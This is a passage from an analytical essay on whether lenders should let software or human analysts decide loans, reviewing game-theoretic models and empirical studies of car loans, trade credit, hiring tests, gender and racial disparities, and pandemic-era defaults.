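However, banks that gain nothing by lying have no reason to tell the truth either. If every bank reported being sound, the auditor's payoff would be about 0.533, and if they all answered at random, it would be about 0.556. Both are worse than not asking. Iakovlev proves that every fully committed rule has this weakness. Applicants can always give answers unrelated to the truth, so a cautious organisation can't count on doing better than it would with no answers.

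His solution is to follow the rule with probability χ and otherwise let a person read the answer and do what seems best. He interprets χ as the share of cases that software decides and the remainder as human oversight. The applicant answers without knowing whether software or a person will decide.

Suppose applicants are either strong or weak, and all want as large a loan as possible. The software gives a full loan to anyone who says they are strong and nothing to anyone who says they are weak. A person decides half the cases, and she lends more when she thinks the applicant is more likely to be strong. She gives a full loan only if she is certain the applicant is strong, and nothing only if she is certain the applicant is weak.

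If everyone told the truth, both the software and the person would reward "strong", so weak applicants would start lying. Applicants will keep using both answers only if the two are equally attractive, so the person must favour "weak" exactly as much as the software favours "strong". She does that only if she is certain that applicants who say "weak" are strong and those who say "strong" are weak. In this equilibrium, therefore, every applicant lies. The person knows this and decides all her cases correctly, but the software gets all of its cases wrong.

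That is a lot to give up for information, but the amount falls as the software takes over more of the cases. The gap between the software's two answers must be (1 − χ)/χ of a full loan, where χ is the share of decisions automated. This is the whole loan when half the decisions are automated, about a ninth of it at 90 percent, and about a hundredth at 99 percent. The software can then offer two treatments that applicants value almost equally but suit different applicants, like the auditor's small certain score and its gamble. If no such pair exists, the software cannot use the answers profitably.

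The best commitment is therefore to automate most decisions but not all, and the share can be as close to 100 percent as the organisation likes. The rule also has to change as automation increases. If a lender raised automation from 90 to 99 percent and kept the gap of a ninth, the advantage the software gives one answer would outweigh anything the person could do, and every applicant would give that answer.

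Asking for less detail can help too. In Iakovlev's insurance example, the company faces three types of applicant and earns about 0.21 if it asks nothing. It can guarantee about 0.23 by asking only whether the applicant is the safest type. If it fully committed to a rule and asked for the exact type, it could earn 0.27, but only if applicants chose to answer truthfully.

The guarantee depends on Iakovlev's assumption that applicants never all give the same answer, and none of his mechanisms can prevent them from doing so. The assumption matters because partial commitment works by making random answers unattractive. If the answers meant nothing, the human decision-maker would ignore them, but the software would still favour one, so everybody would choose it, which the model excludes. Iakovlev defends the assumption by citing experimental evidence that people avoid such uniform answers. A lender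 whose applicants share advice online might find this defence less convincing.

Human oversight in Iakovlev's model also differs from the review band because the reviewer takes cases at random. Much of her value comes from prompting people to answer honestly even in cases she never sees. A lender could combine the two by keeping the review band and adding a small random sample of cases at every level of risk. The sample would be useless, however, if the reviewer just confirmed the software's recommendations, since applicants would then face the same rule in every case.

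### Whether borrowers repay a machine

Who makes a lending decision may affect whether borrowers repay. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) adapts the trust game, in which one player gives money to another, who then chooses whether to return some of it, to lending. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision than when the lender had made it. The drop was larger when the lender had delegated to an algorithm rather than to another person, even though the experiment kept the monetary incentives and what the players could observe the same. Borrowers explained that lenders who delegated, particularly to an algorithm, seemed to make little effort and be uninvolved.

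Even a small drop in repayment could matter to a lender. For the hypothetical lender in the previous section, a default leaves it $6,000 worse off than a repayment, so one extra default per hundred loans costs it an average of $60 per loan. If software saves a $50 review and chooses borrowers as well as human reviewers do, a rise in defaults of more than about 0.8 percentage points would wipe out the saving.

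Experiments without algorithms support the borrowers' explanation. In *Receiving credit*, people earned larger rewards for a fair decision when they made it themselves than when a delegate made it. In *Doing Well by doing good*, an investor could either give money to another player or leave the choice to a second investor. The recipient rewarded both investors but gave more to the one who had decided. An algorithm cannot benefit from a reward, so a borrower's goodwill may disappear when an algorithm makes the decision.

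People may also cooperate less with a machine to protect themselves. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study of five games in which participants cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT had decided for the other player, because they expected it to be selfish. A lender could correct that fear by showing that its software treats people fairly, but this would not help with borrowers who feel that nobody made an effort for them.

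Outside the laboratory, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) compared human and AI communication in debt collection with 3,514 participants in eleven European countries. Participants saw the human version as fairer and more likely to make people reciprocate, and the AI version as more efficient. The researchers measured perceptions, not repayments. Two of the three work at PAIR Finance, a debt-collection company.

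The effect on real loans could be much smaller than in a game. Borrowers who miss a payment damage their credit records and may lose their car, and many default because they can't pay, not because they are unwilling to. Customers of a large bank may also never have seen the loan as a personal favour. The effect seems most likely to persist where the lender knows the borrower and has little power to enforce repayment.

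Lenders in the trust game nevertheless delegated more readily to algorithms than to people. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, also found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, and Hüholt and Szech (2026) found the same for a moral choice about a real donation. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, clients preferred investment algorithms to finance professionals whose pay depended on the client's results, and liked professionals on a fixed payment least. Delegation theory would predict this order if clients worry mainly about the other party's motives. But clients who tended to shift blame onto others also delegated more, so some of the appeal may have little to do with better decisions.

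### How often a person has to decide

Human authority is valuable in both the effort and the gaming models, but the models differ in how much of it an organisation needs. In Iakovlev's model, a person who decides 1 percent of cases can be enough, because every applicant has to allow for the possibility that she will decide theirs. In the numerical case based on Athey and colleagues, that would achieve almost nothing. With a 60 percent AI, the analyst identifies the deals 36 percent of the time if the AI always decides and 63 percent if she always does. If she had a 1 percent chance of deciding and had to investigate before finding out whether she would, her success rate would rise only to about 36.3 percent.

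The difference comes from each model's assumptions about what people want. Iakovlev's applicants are exactly indifferent between two answers, so a slight change in their prospects can determine which one they give. The analyst finds effort burdensome and increases it only in proportion to what she stands to gain.

Rare human decisions look even less promising for keeping borrowers' goodwill. If repayment depends on whether someone took trouble over the borrower's own loan, a lender that automates 99 percent of its decisions keeps that goodwill in only one case in a hundred, unless borrowers also appreciate that a person might have decided. The trust game compared direct decisions with delegated ones and did not test a mixture of the two.

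Both models also assume that the lender predicts how others will respond and chooses accordingly. Lenders in the trust game favoured algorithms over human delegates even though borrowers repaid algorithms less, so some may not have predicted the borrowers' response.

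## Do automated decisions turn out better than human ones?

Comparing default rates is usually a misleading way to judge whether a lender's software decides better than its analysts, because the two handle different applicants.

Suppose the software approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 2 percent of them default. It refers the other 300 to analysts, and 36 of these (12 percent) would default if they got a loan. The analysts reject 60 people, including 18 of the future defaulters, and approve 240. The analysts' loans default at 7.5 percent, almost four times the software's rate. But the analysts started with much riskier applicants and reduced the default rate among them, so the lender cannot tell from the gap who decides better.

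The lender also learns only whether the people it approved repaid. Of the 60 people the analysts rejected, 42 would have repaid, but the lender will never know that. It therefore can't work out how often its analysts turn away good payers, and so can't tell whether their reviews are worth the cost. The default rate among the people an analyst approves is a poor guide too, because she can lower it just by rejecting more people.

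Comparisons between lenders can mislead because borrowers choose where to apply and companies differ in much more than their software. Comparing a single lender before and after a change avoids some of these problems. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that scoring raised profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. Screening out high-risk borrowers and offering more generous loans to low-risk ones contributed about equally. The estimate depends on separating the effect of scoring from other changes at the time. It also measures the value of having a score, which either a human analyst or a computer can use.

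### A randomised comparison in car lending

The most direct evidence comes from a large American car lender. In 2013, it introduced an automated system that could replace its underwriters, then chose at random whether the system or an underwriter would decide each application. Jansen and colleagues analysed the results, which covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships. About 140,000 of these applications became loans. The borrowers were risky, paying about 19 percent interest on average, and nearly a quarter defaulted.

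The underwriters worked from guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The system instead used a scoring rule that was fairly simple by current standards. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, it put facts such as the borrower's credit score and income into an equation whose weights came from a regression, a standard statistical method.

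The researchers measured profit as what the lender made on a loan divided by what it had paid to acquire the loan. The underwriters' loans made 26.4 percent, and the system's made 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about a tenth. The system's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, even though their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. Higher rates usually make loans harder to repay, so these results suggest that the system matched prices to risks better.

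Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate their eventual profit. These estimates don't seem to explain the result, because the system's advantage was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had already passed.

Random assignment gave the system and the human decision-makers the same mix of applicants. Their borrowers still differed, because each side chose whom to approve and what rate to offer, and the dealer could pick another lender's bid. The experiment therefore compares the two lending processes as a whole, and can't show how much of the system's advantage came from approval, pricing or competing for the deal. The system made about 49 percent of the loans, so it did not earn more simply by accepting far fewer deals.

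Sasha Indarte, an economist who discussed the work of Jansen and colleagues at a 2021 conference, noted that the data left out rejected applicants. The researchers could have used data on those applicants to check whether the two groups were alike before the decisions were made.

### Where the underwriters fell behind

The researchers also divided the loans into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio, a measure of how heavily a borrower is in debt. The table shows, for each group, how many percentage points more profit the system's loans made than the underwriters'.

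| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The gap is largest among borrowers with low scores and heavy debts. By credit score alone, the advantage was 4.1 points in the lowest quarter and 1.9 in the highest. These figures still show an advantage among borrowers with high scores, although Jansen and colleagues say in the published abstract that the two perform similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. The scores in the top quarter are high only by this lender's standards.

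One explanation is that the underwriters' interests differed from the lender's. According to Indarte, the lender paid them an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter could win more contracts by offering lower rates. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125 percent of the car's value, the lender's rules required the underwriter to get an exception and charge more, but she could make a competitive offer just below that limit.

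The underwriters' loans bunched just below that limit. The borrowers there had lower scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies, and the underwriters undercut the system's rates by more than they did just above the limit. Within three years, the system's loans just below the limit were about 8 percentage points less likely to default than the underwriters'. The system's profit advantage was 7.5 points there, compared with 2.3 points on other loans near the limit. The researchers checked for signs that underwriters had inflated the cars' recorded values to get loans under the limit, and found none.

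The limit was meant to restrict risky lending, but it gave underwriters a reason to concentrate risky loans in one place. The lender might have reduced this problem without replacing the underwriters, for example by raising the interest rate gradually as loans got larger relative to the car's value.

The other explanation is that some loans are too complex for a person to assess well. The researchers trained a model on loans from before the experiment to predict default, and measured complexity by how large its errors were likely to be for a given kind of loan. The system's advantage grew with complexity, even after they accounted for the risk of default. This is evidence against the common view that software should handle the easy cases and people the difficult ones.

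It doesn't quite refute that view, because the underwriters were using tiers. A tier treats everyone in it alike, so it loses information that the equation keeps, and an underwriter with a better tool might have done better on complex loans. Indarte also pointed out that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, in which case the growing gap could be further evidence of poor incentives. She suggested testing whether the underwriters beat the system at maximising their own pay.

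### Letting people adjust a model

A supplier that delivers goods and lets the customer pay later is making a loan, known as trade credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 such lenders, all of which used a credit-scoring service called Credit2B. The service uses a learned model to predict whether a customer will pay late, then turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers and relied heavily on these recommendations, and lenders' internal controls limited how far staff could depart from them.

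At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider. It started at the recommended credit limit, and the lenders could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. The researchers followed both groups until February 2019.

Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 percent more than the others did. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Their average increase was much larger than their average cut, so they seem to have used the slider partly to give more credit to customers whom the model had underrated.

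Customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores both improved more across the portfolios of lenders with the slider than in the other group. This reduction in credit risk came entirely from private companies with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. A small business's online presence apparently gave the model enough information to replace much of what the lender knew.

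The slider made credit risk worse where lenders were competing for a customer. Future sales orders also rose more in the group with the slider than in the group without it, so staff may have accepted extra risk to win business. A model that predicts only late payment cannot account for that trade-off.

Three months is too short to judge the loans' final outcomes, and a later credit score does not measure actual losses. Costello also sits on the scoring service's advisory board.

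### How both results can be true

The car lender replaced people with a scoring rule, while the trade-credit lenders gave people more freedom to adjust a model. People can improve the software's decisions even if they would make worse ones by themselves.

The hypothetical lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. Of its 1,000 applicants, 100 would default. Using software that rejects 60 of these defaulters and 100 good payers, the lender earns $600,000. Using an analyst working alone who rejects 50 defaulters and 150 good payers, it earns $500,000. If the lender has to pick one, it should pick the software.

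But the analyst may have information about a few applicants that the software lacks. Suppose she rejects 20 applicants the software approved, 10 of whom would have defaulted. That adds $40,000, bringing the lender's earnings to $640,000 before her pay. If she then rejects another 100 on a hunch, and only 5 of those would have defaulted, the lender loses $70,000. It now earns $570,000, less than it would have earned using the software alone.

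Trade-credit lenders are also more likely to have useful private information. They deal with the same customers every month and see those customers' orders rise or fall, whereas a car-loan underwriter may never meet the borrower.

### Overruling a hiring test

Lending records make it hard to tell whether people override software because of what they know or because of a hunch. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines this question at 15 companies that hired low-skilled service workers. The companies introduced a job test that recommended some applicants over others, but let managers make the final choice. According to an early version of the paper (Li, Hoffman and Kahn), the test reached the companies' 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that did not.

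Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer, which was valuable to these companies because they spent a lot on training.

Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If they had overruled it because they noticed something important about an applicant, they should have made better hires. The researchers concluded that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, not because they have better information.

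This result is an average, so some overrides may have been right. A manager may also care about things other than how long someone stays. But the result suggests that an employer should check what happens after overrides before assuming they reflect expertise. The employer might also get better results by allowing overrides only where the test has little information, as with the private companies in the trade-credit experiment.

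### Who gets the loans

Two lenders with the same profits and default rates may serve quite different people. A Peruvian bank's experience shows how automation can affect whom a lender serves. Between March 2012 and August 2013, small-business owners who applied to the bank for working capital took a psychometric test of personality, intelligence and integrity. The bank automatically offered a loan to everyone who scored above a cut-off, and the score determined the amount. If an applicant scored below the cut-off, a loan officer visited the business, checked its credit score and decided whether to lend.

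Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. People a few points apart on the test are likely to be similar in other ways, even though the bank did not assign them at random, so a sudden change at the cut-off probably comes from the change in how the bank decided.

Just below the cut-off, about 80 percent of both men and women got an offer. About 48 percent of the men took out a new loan from any lender within six months, but women were 18 percentage points less likely to do so, after allowing for differences such as age, sales and type of business. Women who did borrow got loans that were 61 percent smaller. Just above the cut-off, everyone got an offer, and the researchers could not detect either gap. They think loan officers approved women as readily as men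 but on worse terms, which a check of approval rates would have missed.

Automatic approval did not raise defaults. Two years after applying, people just above the cut-off were no more likely to have overdue debts than those just below it. Those above it included some applicants whom the bank's traditional screening had rejected (about 15 percent of the men near the cut-off), so the study partly overcomes the problem of missing outcomes.

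The samples were small, however. The comparison of new loans covers only 279 applicants, so it could have missed a modest rise in defaults. The bank was also new to this kind of lending. The researchers found no gap between men and women in borrowing from other lenders before the pilot, and suggest that inexperienced officers may have been more biased. Automation might therefore remove less bias at a bank with experienced officers.

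Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered loans to small American businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full, and each business's payroll determined how much it could borrow. Lenders that automated used software to take in applications and verify payrolls, not to predict who would default.

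Fintech lenders made 17.4 percent of the loans in the study but 53.6 percent of those to Black-owned businesses. This could reflect where the owners applied, so the researchers also compared small banks that automated their processing during the programme with similar banks that did not. At the banks that automated, the share of loans going to Black-owned businesses started at 4.4 percent and rose by 6 percentage points more than at the others. Part of that increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas, but it was still 4.3 points when the researchers compared similar businesses and loans.

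They also used about 280,000 completed loan applications from Lendio, a marketplace that sent each one to a bank or a fintech almost at random. Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get the loan at conventional lenders, but there was no difference at fintechs. Businesses could not choose where Lendio sent them, so their preferences cannot explain the gap.

Differences in credit risk cannot easily explain the gap either, since the lenders could not lose money on a default. The banks had far more applications than they could process, so their staff had to decide whom to serve first. The researchers attribute part of the gap to racial discrimination in these choices, and found that automation had a larger effect in areas with more hostility towards Black people. They had to infer the race of most business owners from their names and locations.

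An ordinary lender's software may not have the same effect, because it also has to predict repayment. A model that learns from past decisions may repeat any bias in them. Arraiz and colleagues cite other studies that found no reduction in racial discrimination among lenders that relied on algorithms, and suggest that the Peruvian test may have avoided this problem because it did not use past lending decisions.

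### Why a better average does not settle the matter

In the car-loan experiment, people did worse on average than the system that replaced them, and in Peru, automatic approval did not lead to more defaults. Giving people more influence over a model helped some trade-credit lenders with some customers, but managers who overruled the hiring test mostly got worse results. On this evidence, a lender should not assume that its analysts beat a decent scoring rule, particularly if it pays them for each loan.

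The lender might still want to keep some reviews, because an average can hide cases where people do better. Suppose the system has an advantage of 3 percentage points on 95 percent of loans, while underwriters have an advantage of 9 points on the other 5 percent. The system's average advantage would be 2.4 points, the same as in two of the groups in the table above. If the lender could recognise the 5 percent in advance and send only those to underwriters, it would gain another 0.45 points on average. Otherwise, it should let the system decide every loan. The car-loan experiment did not test a combination like this, or underwriters who could see the system's assessment.

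On a loan that cost the lender $15,000, a gap of 2.7 points would be worth $405, about ten times the average payment of $41 per contract. Most of the gain from automation therefore came from better decisions rather than from saving that payment. The result also reflects how this lender managed its underwriters. A lender with better guidelines and incentives might have had much less to gain.

The advantage could also change over time. Indarte asked whether competition would erode the extra profit once other lenders adopted similar systems. A comparison made in ordinary years can't show how either people or software would perform in a shock such as the pandemic.

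A lender that stops using underwriters also can no longer check whether they would now do better. To keep checking, it could send a small random share of applications to people. At the car lender's volume, 1 percent would be 20,000 applications, or about 1,400 loans if the same proportion were approved and taken up. That would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in default rates, but not one as small as the 1.6 points in the original experiment.

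## How does an applicant's risk affect whether a person decides?

Lenders usually let software decide on applicants who are clearly good or clearly bad risks and send the uncertain ones to a person, as the review band predicts. An applicant's chance of reaching a person should therefore rise and then fall as predicted risk increases.

Records of approved loans show only the first half of this pattern. Suppose a lender decides 1,000 applications as follows.

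| Applicants | Software approves | Software rejects | Analysts approve | Analysts reject | Automated share of applications | Automated share of approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 strong | 380 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 300 middling | 60 | 0 | 140 | 100 | 20% | 30% |
| 300 weak | 0 | 270 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 0% |

Software decides most applications from both low-risk and high-risk applicants. Among approved loans, automated decisions only become rarer as risk rises, because this group excludes the 270 automatic rejections.

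### Which car loans software approves

Khoei's study, which has the most detailed evidence on how lenders divide decisions between software and analysts, also leaves out rejections. It covers 4.45 million American new-car loans from 2018 to 2022. Software approved about 84 percent of them. Seven lenders, including Capital One, Ford Credit and Mercedes-Benz Financial, relied almost entirely on software. Eight others, including Ally, Toyota and Santander, used both software and analysts, while Fifth Third Bank used only analysts.

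Similar companies automated loan decisions to different degrees. At Nissan's finance arm, for example, analysts approved more than half of the loans, while GM Financial relied far more on software. Khoei found that automation rates stayed largely stable from 2018 to 2022, despite the pandemic and improvements in technology.

The lenders that relied on software alone tended to have safer borrowers. On loans made before the pandemic, their borrowers' average credit score was 757, compared with 735 at the mixed lenders. Within 36 months, 2.2 percent of their loans defaulted, compared with 8.3 percent at the mixed lenders.

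At Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of automatic approval also rises with the applicant's credit score, both gradually and in jumps at round-number cut-offs. Volkswagen's two jumps, of 20 and 24 percentage points, are larger than Nissan's jump of 16.

### How the jumps isolate the effect of automation

Software and analysts normally handle different applicants, but the jumps allow a fairer comparison of the two. As in the Peruvian bank's test, people just above and just below a cut-off are similar risks, but here those just above it are more likely to be approved automatically. If their loans default more often than the general trend in scores would suggest, automation is a likely cause.

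Suppose software approves 30 percent of loans just below a cut-off and 40 percent just above it, and the default rate is 0.2 percentage points higher just above. The cut-off therefore changes who decides in only one loan in ten. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, having software decide must raise the default rate on those loans by 2 percentage points (0.2 divided by 0.1). Economists call this method a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

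Khoei made the comparison both before and after the pandemic began, so that any permanent difference at the cut-offs would cancel out. Borrowers on either side had similar incomes and were equally likely to have a co-borrower. Before the pandemic, their loan terms also did not detectably differ between software and analysts.

### What happened in the pandemic

Near the cut-offs, Khoei detected no difference in defaults between software and analysts before the pandemic. Afterwards, loans that software approved became more likely to default than loans that analysts approved. Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with mixed lenders, which includes borrowers at all credit scores. The table shows how much defaults rose relative to the comparison group, in percentage points.

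| Comparison | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software against analysts, near the cut-offs | 3.6 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Fully automated lenders against mixed lenders | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The estimates of 3.6 and 1.9 points are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. If automation had no effect, chance would produce estimates at least that far from zero between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

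The rise in defaults at fully automated lenders came mainly from riskier borrowers. Among people with below-median credit scores, 12-month defaults rose by 2.6 points more than among people with higher scores, for whom Khoei detected no rise. A below-median income added 0.8 points, and an unusually large loan for the car's value added 0.5. The fully automated lenders also raised their interest rates by about 0.4 points relative to the mixed lenders, mostly for borrowers with low scores or low incomes.

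Khoei attributes the gap in defaults to models that lenders had trained on pre-pandemic data. Government aid and payment holidays kept credit scores high even as borrowers' prospects got worse. Analysts could discount those scores and be wary of workers in industries that were laying people off, while the software kept assessing applicants the same way until lenders had new repayment data. Consistent with this, software approved larger loans than analysts did after the pandemic began, and the gap narrowed when Khoei extended the data to three years. But loan records don't include the analysts' reasoning, so Khoei infers their foresight from the terms they offered.

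### How far to trust the pandemic results

The study is a job-market paper, which a doctoral student presents when applying for academic posts, so its numbers may still change. The estimates near the cut-offs also look too large. After the pandemic began, crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automation by only about 5.6 percentage points, once Khoei allowed for the gradual trend. If automating those extra loans made them 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within 24 months, the default rate just above the cut-off would rise by about 0.5 percentage points. But Khoei's summary figures imply that the total default rate among all later loans near the cut-offs was only about 0.5 percent.

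The margins of error are also wide. The 36-month effect of 14.3 points could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 26 points. The finding of no difference before the pandemic is just as imprecise, since the gap over 36 months could plausibly have been more than 10 points in either direction.

The comparison between lenders has a different problem, because defaults fell sharply in the pandemic. Khoei's summary figures imply that about 1.9 percent of loans made before the pandemic defaulted within 12 months, compared with about 0.5 percent of later ones. Mixed lenders started at 2.5 percent and fully automated lenders at 0.4 percent. If defaults had fallen by three quarters everywhere, the rate would have dropped by about 1.9 percentage points at the mixed lenders and 0.3 points at the automated ones. That 1.6-point difference, which is larger than the 1.2 points Khoei found, would look like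 a deterioration at the automated lenders even if their software worked as well as before.

Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores and incomes in the same period, which removes some of this distortion but probably not all of it, because a 22-point gap in average credit scores seems too small to explain a sixfold difference in defaults. The distortion would also be largest among risky borrowers, whose defaults could fall the most.

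Fewer defaults do not necessarily mean more profit, because analysts who become stricter in a crisis may also reject many applicants who would have repaid. Khoei's results are therefore reasonable evidence that analysts became more cautious than software, but weaker evidence that they made better decisions.

### Letting software approve risky mortgages

An American policy change let software decide some of the riskiest mortgage applications in ordinary times. From April 2013, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) required a person to underwrite any mortgage it insured if the borrower had a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43 percent of income. The FHA dropped this requirement in August 2016, so its automated scorecard could accept such borrowers without a person underwriting the loan. The scorecard uses more than a hundred facts about each application and could still refer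 the borrower to a person.

"Automated" here refers only to the assessment of the borrower's credit. FHA guidance requires an underwriter to assess the property appraisal whatever the scorecard's result, and the lender remains accountable for following FHA's rules.

Gao, Yi and Zhang, in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, compared loans from the year before the change with loans from the year after. They first estimated how many loans low-score borrowers would have taken at each debt ratio if the rule had stayed. They started with the numbers from the year before and added the change among higher-score borrowers, whom the rule never affected. Because the two groups differ greatly in size, the researchers expressed each group's loan counts relative to its own number of loans with debt ratios up to 35 percent, which the change barely affected.

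For example, suppose that for every 1,000 loans at those low ratios, the number at a ratio of 46 percent rose from 10 to 30 among low-score borrowers after the change, and from 50 to 52 among higher-score borrowers. The researchers would then expect the low-score number to have also risen by 2, to 12, without the change, and would attribute the other 18 loans to the change.

Before the change, 8 to 9 percent of loans to low-score borrowers had debt ratios above 43 percent. Five months after it, nearly 37 percent did. Some of these borrowers would otherwise have taken a smaller loan to stay under the limit, but the total number of loans to low-score borrowers also rose by 10.3 percent. The researchers found no such effect when they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened a year earlier.

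Gao and colleagues found no rise in delinquency among borrowers with low scores and high debts, relative to other borrowers, when the number of loans to this group more than doubled. If the new borrowers had been much worse risks, the group's delinquency rate should have risen. A loan counted as delinquent if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years, which happened to about 14 percent of the group. The finding also held in the counties where unemployment grew most and over periods of up to five years.

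FHA-insured loans became slightly riskier overall because more of them were now of a risky type. Gao and colleagues estimate that the change increased the volume of FHA lending by 1.1 percent and raised the overall delinquency rate from 5.9 percent to about 6.0 percent, a proportional rise of 1.6 percent. Lending rose by about 11 percent among white borrowers with low scores, but by only about 1 percent among Black borrowers, too little to distinguish from no change.

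This suggests that human review had been preventing loans without making the remaining ones much safer. However, manually underwritten loans also have to meet stricter rules, including minimum savings, maximum debt ratios and written explanations for past credit problems, according to Carrington Mortgage Services' *CMS Third Party Originator FHA Loan Guideline Updates* (2025). The 2016 change removed these rules along with the human review, so it doesn't show that the underwriters' judgement was useless.

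Fannie Mae made a similar change that involved only software. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, explains that Fannie Mae's program had included undisclosed restrictions on applicants with debt ratios above 45 percent, because Fannie Mae doubted the accuracy of data on income and debts. It removed the restrictions in July 2017, after the data had improved. Approval rates rose by about 5 percentage points in a county that relied entirely on the program, relative to one that did not use it, and Rahman detected no rise in delinquency.

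### Which scores managers change

Applicants in the middle of the risk range also get the most attention when a person looks at every case. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 credit ratings that a large American bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer's risk from 1 to 15, with 15 the riskiest. A manager then reviewed the file, including soft information such as the quality of the customer's leadership, and set the final rating.

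Most of the ratings that managers changed were in the middle of the scale. This fits the idea that a person can add most when a case is uncertain, though a middling rating also leaves more room to move in both directions. Managers usually changed ratings towards higher risk, and sometimes moved a customer from 7 to 13. Their incentives may partly explain this caution, because the bank judged them by how much risk it took on and employed separate loan officers to find new business.

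The changes became smaller over the years, either because the scorecard improved or because managers came to rely on it more. Harding and Vasconcelos also trained machine-learning models that correctly predicted more than 95 percent of the managers' final ratings, mostly from financial data. A bank might therefore automate much of what the managers did. But predicting the ratings may have been easier than it sounds, because the average customer appeared in the data more than eight times.

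The study doesn't show whether the managers improved the ratings. Harding and Vasconcelos did not compare the ratings with loan outcomes because the data contain only 359 defaults and the bank often renegotiated loans.

### Why automate the safe applicants first?

Car lenders tend to automate the approval of safe applicants and leave riskier ones to people. But in the randomised car-loan comparison by Jansen and colleagues, the system's advantage over underwriters was largest among risky borrowers. On a $15,000 loan, it was worth about $615 in the lowest quarter of credit scores and $285 in the highest. If a lender with these results could automate only half of its decisions, it would gain most by starting with its riskiest applicants.

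The two facts do not directly conflict. The underwriters in that comparison worked without the system's help, and their pay encouraged risky lending. A mixed lender sends its analysts only the cases the software could not settle, and may pay them differently. Even so, the FHA's experience also suggests that software can handle risky borrowers in ordinary times, so lenders need some other reason not to let it decide these cases.

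One possible reason is that mistakes about risky applicants cost more. Suppose a lender's new software has an unnoticed flaw that doubles the number of defaults, and each extra default costs the lender $6,000. The flaw would cost $6,000 on 100 loans with a 1 percent risk of default, but $60,000 on 100 loans with a 10 percent risk. Real differences in risk can be large too. According to BAM's *Inside FHA's Annual Report to Congress*, FHA loans that combine a low credit score, a high debt ratio and a small down payment default early about three times as often as the rest.

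A lender that does not yet trust its software should therefore try it on safe applicants first. But analysts make mistakes too, and those also cost more on risky loans. If the lender has good evidence that the software decides better than its analysts, higher stakes are a reason to use it sooner.

Analysts might instead know things about risky applicants that the software does not. Khoei cites earlier research in which soft information mattered most for borrowers with low scores. Rahman found that the change at Fannie Mae raised approvals less in counties with more loan officers per applicant, perhaps because officers had already found ways to approve people the software would not. But for years FHA underwriters had to gather extra information about risky borrowers, and delinquency did not detectably rise when lenders could skip that step. An underwriter who knows an applicant only from documents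 may have little soft information to add.

Khoei's explanation is model risk, the danger that a model will fail when conditions change. In a conference poster, Khoei describes human underwriters as a safeguard against it. This would resolve the puzzle, because analysts could do worse than software on risky applicants in ordinary years and still be worth keeping for a crisis, when those applicants become hardest to predict.

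Whether it is worth keeping analysts as insurance against a crisis depends heavily on the disputed size of the pandemic effect. If analysts' loans default 1.6 percentage points more often in ordinary times, as in the randomised comparison, a mixed lender whose analysts approve a quarter of its loans would have a default rate about 0.4 points higher than a fully automated lender's. If its rate were 2.6 points lower in a crisis, the mixed lender would break even when crises affected about 13 percent of its lending, or two years in every fifteen. If the crisis benefit were only a quarter as large, crises would have to affect about 38 percent of its lending for it to break even. These figures are rough, because they combine two very different groups of borrowers and ignore the analysts' pay.

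Lenders also made little use of this insurance when the pandemic came. Khoei reports a shift of 2.6 percentage points from software to analysts, and thinks it was small because lenders could not quickly find and train more staff. However, in the regression behind this figure, the shift is at the fully automated lenders, which by Khoei's account had no analysts. The summary figures imply that software's share of all loans rose slightly, from about 83 to 84 percent. Near the cut-offs at Nissan and Volkswagen, it rose from 28 to about 41 percent.

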